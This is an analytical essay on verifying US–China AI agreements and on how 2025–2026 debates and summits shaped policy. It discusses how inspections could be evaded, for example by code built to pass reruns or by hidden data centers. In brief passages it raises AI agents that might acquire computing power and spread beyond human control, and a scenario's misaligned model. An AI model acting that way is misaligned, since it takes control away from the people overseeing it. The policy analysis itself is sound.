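**Declaring and counting chips.** Companies would declare how many AI chips they own and where they keep them, and inspectors would compare this with manufacturers' and sellers' records. Baker and colleagues build their system around chips because they are easier to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which can be stolen and take up almost no space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking the chips themselves, because finding a secret data center appears difficult.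 The main gap is that the starting count might miss chips that were smuggled before the agreement or made off the books.

**Inspecting data centers.** Inspectors visit, check that the chips are the declared ones and look for signs of tampering. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site alongside staff, question them and read the logs. It says that getting an unapproved training run past them would be like getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. That seems plausible at sites where inspectors are present, but they can't monitor a site they don't know about, and they can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

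**Monitoring power and networks.** Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. If the declared jobs account for only 80 percent of that work, inspectors ask about the rest. A small job can go undetected if it falls within the meters' margin of error. Network taps copy the data that chips send one another, which can reveal large training runs because chips that train a large model together have to exchange a great deal of data. Taps could reveal much more than meters, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and engineers still have to develop reliable ways to analyze the recorded data.

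**Checking declared workloads.** A company hands over its code, its data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors rerun parts of the training on a small cluster of computers that both countries have secured, to see whether they get the same results. If 5 percent of the stages were false, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false stage. The weak point is that a company could design its code or data to pass the rerun.

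It is harder to check whether a data center is also training a model when its owner says it only answers customers' questions. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, inspectors would need something like a method that accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation, or machines that wipe their memory every few minutes. The standard has to be high because 5 percent of the computation in a data center with 100,000 chips is equivalent to the output of 5,000 chips. The paper's author knew of no prototype that met it.

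Security features built into chips could also help inspectors check an agreement. One, called secure boot, lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of what the chip did. Another, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing the model and without the company seeing the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. The big problem is that Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia's chips had no hidden way around their own security, and American officials would have to believe the same about Huawei's. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack the current versions of these features anyway.

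**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** A government can spy and take satellite photographs without the other side's permission. But if it learns of a violation from a spy, it may be unable to convince others without exposing the spy. Whistleblower programs and interviews with staff need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person in a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. Those odds would be lower if the government could imprison a whistleblower's family.

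Baker and colleagues think that several of these methods together could eventually make states confident that others are complying, but that it will probably still be possible to evade the technical ones until there is much more research and testing. More than a year later, Leicht and Singer still called the science of verification "nascent". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, also says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research. So AI Frontiers' claim that a slowdown could begin whenever politicians are ready is too strong as a claim about every kind of limit. It is more reasonable for limits on very large training runs in known buildings with inspectors inside.

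### Why a computing limit wears out

Suppose the two countries agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A 90-day run of that size therefore takes about 32,000 chips, which would be hard to hide.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, and chips didn't improve at all, the requirements would fall like this:

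| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same result | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

After a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with a sixth of the computing that triggers a declaration. After two years, the project would be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe. Aschenbrenner estimates slower algorithmic progress, a bit over threefold a year, but even at that rate the number of chips needed would fall to about 3,200 in two years.

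A limit of 10²⁶ training operations would already have missed an important Chinese model, DeepSeek's V3, from which the company built R1. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Not every developer publishes such figures, and a foreign government that had to guess them could miss a violation or suspect one that hadn't happened.

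Mistakes in the chip count also matter more as time passes. Huawei and Cambricon together planned to produce about 1.25 million AI chips in 2026. If inspectors missed 2 percent of those, 25,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Even if three of them were needed to match one chip in the table, they would equal about 8,300 of the table's chips, which is far too few for the original run but more than enough a year later.

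The negotiators could lower the threshold every year. To keep up with sixfold annual progress, they would have to divide it by 36 in two years, and inspectors would soon be visiting universities and ordinary companies. Or they could limit the computing power that goes into research, since people discover better algorithms by running experiments. Baker and colleagues mention rules on chip production and on expensive experiments as a costly way to keep verification workable for longer. Kokotajlo's idea of reserving 80 percent of a company's computing power for customers would have a similar effect, but inspectors would have to distinguish that use from research, which they can't yet do reliably.

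Computing limits can still be useful, because the 900 chips in the table only reproduce a two-year-old result. By then a lab with 32,000 chips could train something much better. A limit can slow progress at the frontier and warn each government that the other is about to advance it. But it is a poor way to permanently prevent everyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification should mainly ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

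### What the nuclear powers did about verification

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades arguing about instruments and inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections on the ground. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

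In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure the size of a Soviet explosion from far away. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was meant to settle that doubt. Each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favored putting a cable in a hole near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, and the experiment let both sides compare the two methods. In 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules, and the treaty came into force.

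*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites the experiment as a case of rivals working together on verification despite intense hostility. The two countries could run a similar experiment for AI. Each would let the other attach sensors to one data center that contained nothing secret, run a mix of declared and undeclared jobs, and see how many of the undeclared ones the visitors caught. Officials would then have a measured error rate to argue about, though they would still have to decide what rate was acceptable, as they did in 1963.

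The comparison is less encouraging because AI negotiators would have less time. A limit of 150 kilotons meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, but if AI negotiators took 16 years to agree on how to measure a training run, the limit in their treaty would be obsolete long before they finished. An explosion is also simpler to measure than an AI project, since the treaty limited only its size.

In the essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon warn people who work on AI against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country isn't diverting nuclear material from power plants to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. A US–China deal on AI would be of the second kind, but it would be unusually demanding because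 it would also require accounting for material inside civilian industry, as the agency does. Panda and McKeon think politics was a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. They still want technical experts to prepare now, because a political opening might not last long.

Washington could practice checking compliance on American labs without China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for slowing down those labs, says the same ideas are also promising for an international agreement, with some changes. Inspectors who had spent a year trying to catch American companies breaking the rules would know more about which methods work.

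### Getting China to accept, and to comply

Verification only reveals a violation; someone then has to respond to it. Baker and colleagues list the usual responses, such as sanctions, export controls and breaking the agreement in return, and note that most of them also hurt the country that uses them.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose using economic pressure before there is an agreement. They argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a pace that binds both countries and be prepared to throttle trade if China refuses.

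Whether a deal freezes China in second place depends on its design. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but China needs a year to reach the point where the United States is today. If both instead agree to stop at a certain level of ability, China catches up once it reaches that level, and the United States gives up its lead. An American negotiator would prefer the first design, and a Chinese negotiator would prefer the second. Salib and Goldstein's threat would be most useful for pushing China toward an agreement that already gave it a fair place. Using the threat to impose the first design would mean trying to make China accept second place, which they say it won't do.

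Chinese leaders might not believe the threat. Throttling trade would also hurt American companies and consumers, so they might expect Washington to give up first. And a government that thinks AI will decide its future may accept a recession to stay in the race. Beijing did not welcome the first American proposals to slow down. Leicht and Singer report that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". They attribute this partly to China's fear that the United States wants to contain its economy, and a threat to its trade would be unlikely to ease that fear. They add that China's position could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

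In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory that would give both countries the best AI, to remove their motive to cheat. Each country would also see what the other's researchers were learning, and gossip between labs, normally treated as a leak, would help keep their AI equally advanced.

A joint lab would make cheating harder in one way that Goldstein and Salib don't dwell on. It would employ the best researchers from both countries, and colleagues would notice if thirty of them disappeared to work on a secret project. But inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centers, and a joint lab requires far more trust than inspections do. A Congress worried about Chinese theft of AI secrets would have to fund a lab that shares them with China.

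At the other extreme, Sheehan proposes that each government make its own AI safer while the two exchange information about threats and ways of testing models. This wouldn't rely on compliance at all. China already requires companies to register and test models, so it has experience to offer. American officials couldn't take Chinese claims about safety on trust, but Sheehan thinks that in a detailed technical conversation they could often tell whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. He expects that without any contact, each side would assume the other is ignoring safety.

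Sheehan opposes trading chips for promises about safety, because a government that makes half-hearted concessions won't solve a problem that keeps changing. His argument makes sense for safety testing, which depends on testers wanting to find problems. It applies less well to a limit on training runs, because inspectors can count chips whatever the owner's attitude. His approach also does nothing to stop either country from racing, and he accepts that it may not be enough. For now, it is the only one of the three that the governments could begin through a channel they have already agreed to set up.

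### Cheating, secret sites and leaks

Aschenbrenner objects to an early treaty because he thinks cheating would be too tempting when a few months of secret work might win everything. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She says the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

The answer depends on how quickly a country could gain an advantage by cheating. If a secret project would need two years to produce that advantage, inspectors can miss it several times and still find it in time. If an AI that automates research could make the same progress in two months, even good inspectors might find the violation too late. Agreements are therefore easiest to enforce before AI research is fully automated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that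 advanced AI could help countries cheat, and that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands this.

Daley adds a problem that inspections can't solve. If the leading country expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly, it has no reason to warn others of what it is doing. An agreement suits two countries that each doubt they can stay ahead. China has tended to catch up within months, which should make Americans doubt that they can stay ahead, though people who expect an intelligence explosion may not be persuaded.

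Secret sites are a stronger objection to a halt than to a system of warnings. A warning system still does some good if it covers most of the chips, because a country would have to cheat without its best data centers. A halt on training an AI that takes 900 chips fails if inspectors don't know about one site. Inspectors might prevent this by monitoring the whole supply chain for AI chips, but the longer the agreement lasts, the more old chips they could lose track of.

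One form of the leakage objection, from Vaynman and Volpe, is that inspectors will see too many secrets. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because better analysis of the same records catches more violations but also reveals more secrets. If a company under inspection then shares less, inspectors are less certain, and opponents of the deal at home can demand more access.

Confidential computing is the main technical answer, since it could let inspectors learn only whether a model had passed or failed. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another and take photographs, is a simpler precedent. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at agreed resolutions, or supply its own plane. A power meter that both sides had taken apart and approved could work in much the same way. Declaring where data centers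 are would also give an enemy targets to bomb, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The other form of the objection is that cooperation on safety will make Chinese AI more capable. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety techniques are rarely so easy to separate from what makes a model capable, and the percentages in Sheehan's example would be hard to measure. Joint work on verification is safer, though *In Which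 Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a partner could plant a back door in shared equipment.

Some doubts are more political than technical. In 2024 the US and China agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that this is no model for agreements on AI safety, because those would probably constrain China's AI development, which the nuclear promise didn't. It adds that Chinese leaders have had no scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow reached two agreements within nine months.

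## Did the rebuttals persuade Washington?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. Brundage and Werner had asked for talks in April 2025, but the agreement doesn't by itself show that the former staff persuaded Washington.

If the rebuttals persuaded officials, there should be some sign of it, such as officials citing the texts, mentioning having read them, talking differently about China, or changing policy. Any of these signs can be misleading. Officials borrow arguments without crediting the source, and people often read an essay and reject it. A policy change may have another cause, and must have one if it began before the argument appeared.

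The former staff also don't all want the same thing. An official could follow Brundage's advice to both compete and cooperate and still reject Kokotajlo's view that speed is the main danger.

### Who read what in 2024 and 2025

Aschenbrenner's argument reached people close to power before the rebuttals did. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump, who had advised her father in his first term but no longer held office, recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI its top recommendation. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission, but the Manhattan Project comparison was already familiar in Washington, since Altman had told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had such a project.

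Aschenbrenner also had the easier task, because people who work on national security already saw China as the main rival. He told them that a new technology would decide the rivalry, while the critics had to convince them that getting it first might not help.

Other critics had challenged the race framing before Adler and Brundage. In October 2024 Tegmark, who had not worked at a frontier lab, called Amodei's entente strategy a suicide race because neither side knew how to control what it was racing to build. He wanted both countries to adopt safety standards at home out of self-interest, then cooperate to stop others from building uncontrollable AI. Mark Brakel, his colleague at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made similar arguments that year. An official who began to doubt the race in 2025 could have got the idea from these critics. The former staff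 could add an insider's account of how labs behave under pressure, but others had already made most of the argument about China.

Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior official reading one of the critics. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could then end up under the power of Chinese AI.

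Vance's answer was more open than his remarks in February, when he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. But he doubted that a pause was possible for much the same reason that the committee in *AI 2027* doesn't shelve Agent-4. He had paid attention to the scenario, but he did not publicly change his mind about China.

Some members of Congress went further. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" in its title. One witness was Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who had co-founded Anthropic. Even there, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about the danger of any country, including the United States, losing control of a superintelligence. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that nobody should release AI from either country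 until they knew it was safe. Neither was in the majority, and worrying about loss of control doesn't commit a politician to giving up the race. Clark shared that worry while favoring tighter export controls.

### What policy did in 2025

The administration kept the race framing all year and titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the ones it had been selling in China, to approved Chinese customers. This changed policy, but it followed Sacks's view that America wins by selling. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted the opposite, as did Brundage, who supports export controls.

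By the end of 2025, a vice president had read one of the critics and a few members of Congress were asking the critics' questions, but the critics had no visible influence on policy toward China. The advocates of dominance hadn't done so well either. Washington was using their term for the contest while allowing China to buy the chips they most wanted to keep from it.

### The lobbying

AI companies had money and access to policymakers, and through 2025 they mostly used both to support the race framing. In March, less than two months after Adler warned that racing was a gamble, his former employer OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its right to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones couldn't.

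In August, investors and executives launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group opposed a patchwork of state regulation, citing the risk of Chinese superiority in AI as one reason.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, although the ban's well-funded supporters had argued that the United States needed it to keep up with China. Senators had other reasons to oppose the ban, including pressure from state governments and worries about child safety, but the vote shows that the argument about China was not enough to settle a domestic dispute.

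Alex Bores, a New York legislator, thinks the companies' public warnings are hard to take at face value. Curi and colleagues quote him saying that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores isn't neutral, since Leading the Future opposed his run for Congress, but officials would have had reason to notice the same thing. When a company says publicly that the race is dangerous while its president funds a group that uses the race as an argument against regulation, officials have an excuse to believe whichever message they prefer.

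### The appeals of 2026

The appeals that Trump publicly answered came in September 2026, mostly from people who still worked at the labs. The employees who signed the July letter had asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, a weaker request than asking for a slowdown. Stronger language soon followed. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has really taken in the stakes.

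Dean Ball worked in the White House in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan. After leaving government and becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he warned that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He was speaking for himself, and someone can fear loss of control and still support the plan's policy of winning the race.

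Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 is the best example of a former employee changing what powerful people were talking about. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that after Coxon's thread went viral, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for the United States to coordinate with China. Within a week, Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry had responded to the debate. Coxon's thread didn't mention China, but it provoked a more visible response than Adler and Brundage had by writing about China at length.

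In a September 12 letter, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI development and, at minimum, promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. He still opposed selling China advanced chips. The letter also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The letter therefore moved him closer to Brundage, who also wants both controls and cooperation, but he did not adopt Adler's view of the race.

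Altman made a more personal appeal, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety. He asked the US government to help bring about a coordinated slowdown and wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness. On September 23 he addressed the United Nations Security Council, where the heads of Anthropic and Hugging Face also briefed ambassadors. His position differed greatly from what he told intelligence officials about China in 2017, though OpenAI was still taking part in the race he wanted governments to slow.

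### How the two governments answered

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Bessent replied that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI," he added, "then nothing else matters." This was a stronger claim than the administration had made in 2025, when Sacks defined winning as a world that ran on American technology. A country can win back lost market share, so by that definition falling behind for a while would not make everything else irrelevant. Bessent's claim makes sense only if the leader in AI gets something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and in that respect the administration had moved toward Aschenbrenner's view.

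Trump clearly knew the argument for slowing down, and he rejected it. He wrote in a September 14 post that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that whoever wins AI wins. When he called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Huang put him on speakerphone in front of a crowd, Trump said that nothing Amodei had written would stop American progress.

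The Chinese foreign ministry said the American discussion amounted to "fear-mongering" and would hamper good global governance of AI, but it did not say AI was safe. Forlini quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, as saying that Xi was unhappy with American efforts to contain Chinese AI and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's letter an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead.

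That suspicion is partly fair. Amodei asked China to accept a speed limit while the United States went on denying it chips, and a speed limit that both countries obeyed would keep the leading country ahead. But Babic's explanation doesn't account for the rest of the letter's reception, because Trump should have liked the speed limit more if it were simply a way to preserve American dominance.

Beijing rejected a slowdown but was willing to talk about safety. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. At the White House on September 24, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards that day while Trump resisted curbs. Bessent may be right that the Chinese won't pause, but his statement doesn't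 cover what else they might accept.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leaders met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start talks between the two governments | When to hold them |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and in how much detail |
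| Shenzhen, November | That "minimum guardrails" would be good, and that humans should take part in major military decisions | What the minimum is, and how to apply the military promise |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording of the September agreement, which is nearly the same. The agreement sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government in November. The White House also announced that the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text still used "AI".

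The channel is the more concrete part. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. After an attack like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a Chinese official might very much want to hear about it, while an American official might see no reason to call. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

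Neither government announced limits on training, a common standard for testing models or inspections. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The two militaries did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst quoted in the story, thought such working-level arrangements might stabilize relations more than personal diplomacy could.

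Bessent described somewhat larger ambitions in a speech on November 10. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but this was not an agreement. Such an exchange would be close to Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel and would include something Brundage recommended after DeepSeek released R1.

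### Shenzhen and the guardrails

Trump met Xi again on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Two months earlier, he had said the only guardrail needed was a good president. This is the clearest change in how he talked about AI and China, though a small one, since he said the same day that he wouldn't allow strong regulation to hold AI back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

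The meeting also produced a promise about military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it from Bessent. The first is that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the second is that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The second is much narrower, because it would allow a general to order an attack and leave drones to choose every target.

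Even the narrow version covers more than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector who watched a human approve a strike couldn't tell whether that person had thought about the decision or just accepted the software's recommendation.

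Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead because that was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two men hugging briefly at a summit that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

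The chip limits were the biggest change in American policy toward Chinese AI that autumn. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had wanted a change in this direction, but they probably had little influence on it. AsiaOne links the debate over chip restrictions to the scandal around Huang, who had just resigned over reports of, among other things, a relationship with a Chinese national suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence.

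### Has the dialogue met?

The US and China have met for their AI dialogue at least once. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during the trade talks just before the September summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts that session with Trump's public statements about guardrails at the time.

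The second session was due in November, but it's unclear whether it happened. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. When he listed the trip's achievements afterward, he mentioned the promise on military AI. It may be that only the leaders discussed AI, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

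Both governments care about trade, so the trade talks that include the AI dialogue will probably continue, and officials with authority will attend. But the trade negotiators could also delay the AI session because of a dispute about soybeans. The Asia Society notes that the 2024 Geneva channel, which the White House and the State Department ran on the American side, did not continue after the change of president.

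### What caused the agreement?

Neither the September appeals by Pachocki, Coxon, Altman and Amodei nor the Hugging Face break-in can explain why the governments decided to talk, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported on July 21 that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit.

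Adler's and Brundage's essays came out a year or more before the May summit, so they could have influenced Washington. But the idea of talks is older than both essays. The Biden administration held a dialogue with China on AI in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise that November. An official who wanted to restart such talks in 2026 could have relied on those precedents without the essays.

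The incidents explain the channel better than they explain the dialogue. The Hugging Face break-in came between the May and September meetings, and a channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to one. Berkowitz says Bessent concentrated on the channel at the talks before the summit. The break-in may therefore have added something practical to a meeting that was going to happen anyway.

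Company leaders' warnings probably helped put AI near the top of the agenda. On September 14, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place on the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Trump and Xi then agreed on much less than Altman and Amodei had asked for. The two executives had wanted the pace of AI to be open to negotiation, but neither president offered that.

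Trump's liking for deals also explains much of why the September summit produced an AI dialogue. The summit also covered tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country, American coal and a two-month extension of the trade truce. An AI dialogue was easy to add to that package because it gave both leaders something to announce and required neither to give up any computing power. Brundage and Werner correctly predicted in 2025 that Trump might like an AI deal, but that doesn't show they persuaded him, since he was making deals with China long before they wrote.

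Asia Times reported another explanation from Chinese state media and commentators, who thought Washington had asked for talks because it was afraid of losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on July 17. The conference can't be the original cause, because it came two months after the May summit. Washington may still have been afraid, but in September Trump was saying that the United States was ahead by a lot.

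Public opinion is the hardest cause to assess. AP-NORC found in an October 2026 survey that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People presumably already thought so before the survey, so politicians may have felt the pressure earlier. But a voter can want AI to slow down because of jobs or electricity bills without having a view on a deal with China. And Trump kept rejecting regulation after the survey came out.

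An older experiment suggests that voters might not see a conflict between racing and cooperating. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment in AI and about cooperation with China. Support for one had little to do with support for the other. If that is still true, a president can promise both to win and to cooperate, roughly as Trump did, without losing many supporters.

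The former staff must have had some influence, since Vance read *AI 2027* and Coxon's thread helped start the September debate. Their arguments may also have reached officials through the labs' current leaders, who know the former staff and have read their work. But nothing on record connects Adler's or Brundage's essays to the decisions of May or September, and there are enough other causes to explain both. That judgement could change if people later describe private conversations they took part in.

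### What kind of argument works on a security audience

Adler's word "containment" is familiar to anyone who has worked on national security, and he takes the threat from China seriously in his essay. He asks officials whether they know what winning would require, without asking them to stop wanting to win. This is probably the least irritating way to raise doubts about the race with a hawk. But a hawk can accept containment and ignore Adler's point that it should be mutual. The November chip limits are containment in the ordinary sense, and they place no requirements on American labs.

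Of the rebuttals, Brundage's case for deal-making comes closest to what happened. Trump kept competing with China while agreeing to limited cooperation, and Bessent defended the two as separate matters, much as Brundage and Werner had hoped a government could. But the administration left out the reassurance they thought was essential, and even tightened chip limits three days before a summit.

Altman tried a cruder version of the same approach, flattering Trump with the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize for slowing AI. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, then accepted a dialogue and an incident channel less than two weeks later. The simplest explanation is that he could accept the channel without giving up any of the American lead, whereas a slowdown might have lost some of it. If so, the size of the concession mattered more than how the request was worded.

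Kokotajlo's scenario is the only one of the three that Vice President Vance has said he read. It is a story, with spies, a stolen model and a committee vote, so it is easier to finish than a policy paper, and it makes loss of control feel possible. But a reader who already fears China can come away fearing it more. Such a reader could reasonably ask, as Vance did, whether China would pause. Kokotajlo's group did not answer that question until July 2026, with Plan A, fourteen months after Vance asked it.

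None of these approaches solves the critics' main difficulty with security officials, who worry about being responsible for a defeat. An official who slows American AI and sees China pull ahead will get the blame. If racing leads to an accident, the blame is spread among companies and rivals, and the official can say that nobody could have stopped racing unilaterally. ABC News quotes Kreps as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

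More modest requests fare better. Before the September summit, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and called communication a starting place (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*). An official can support communication with China and still believe everything Aschenbrenner says about the importance of winning.
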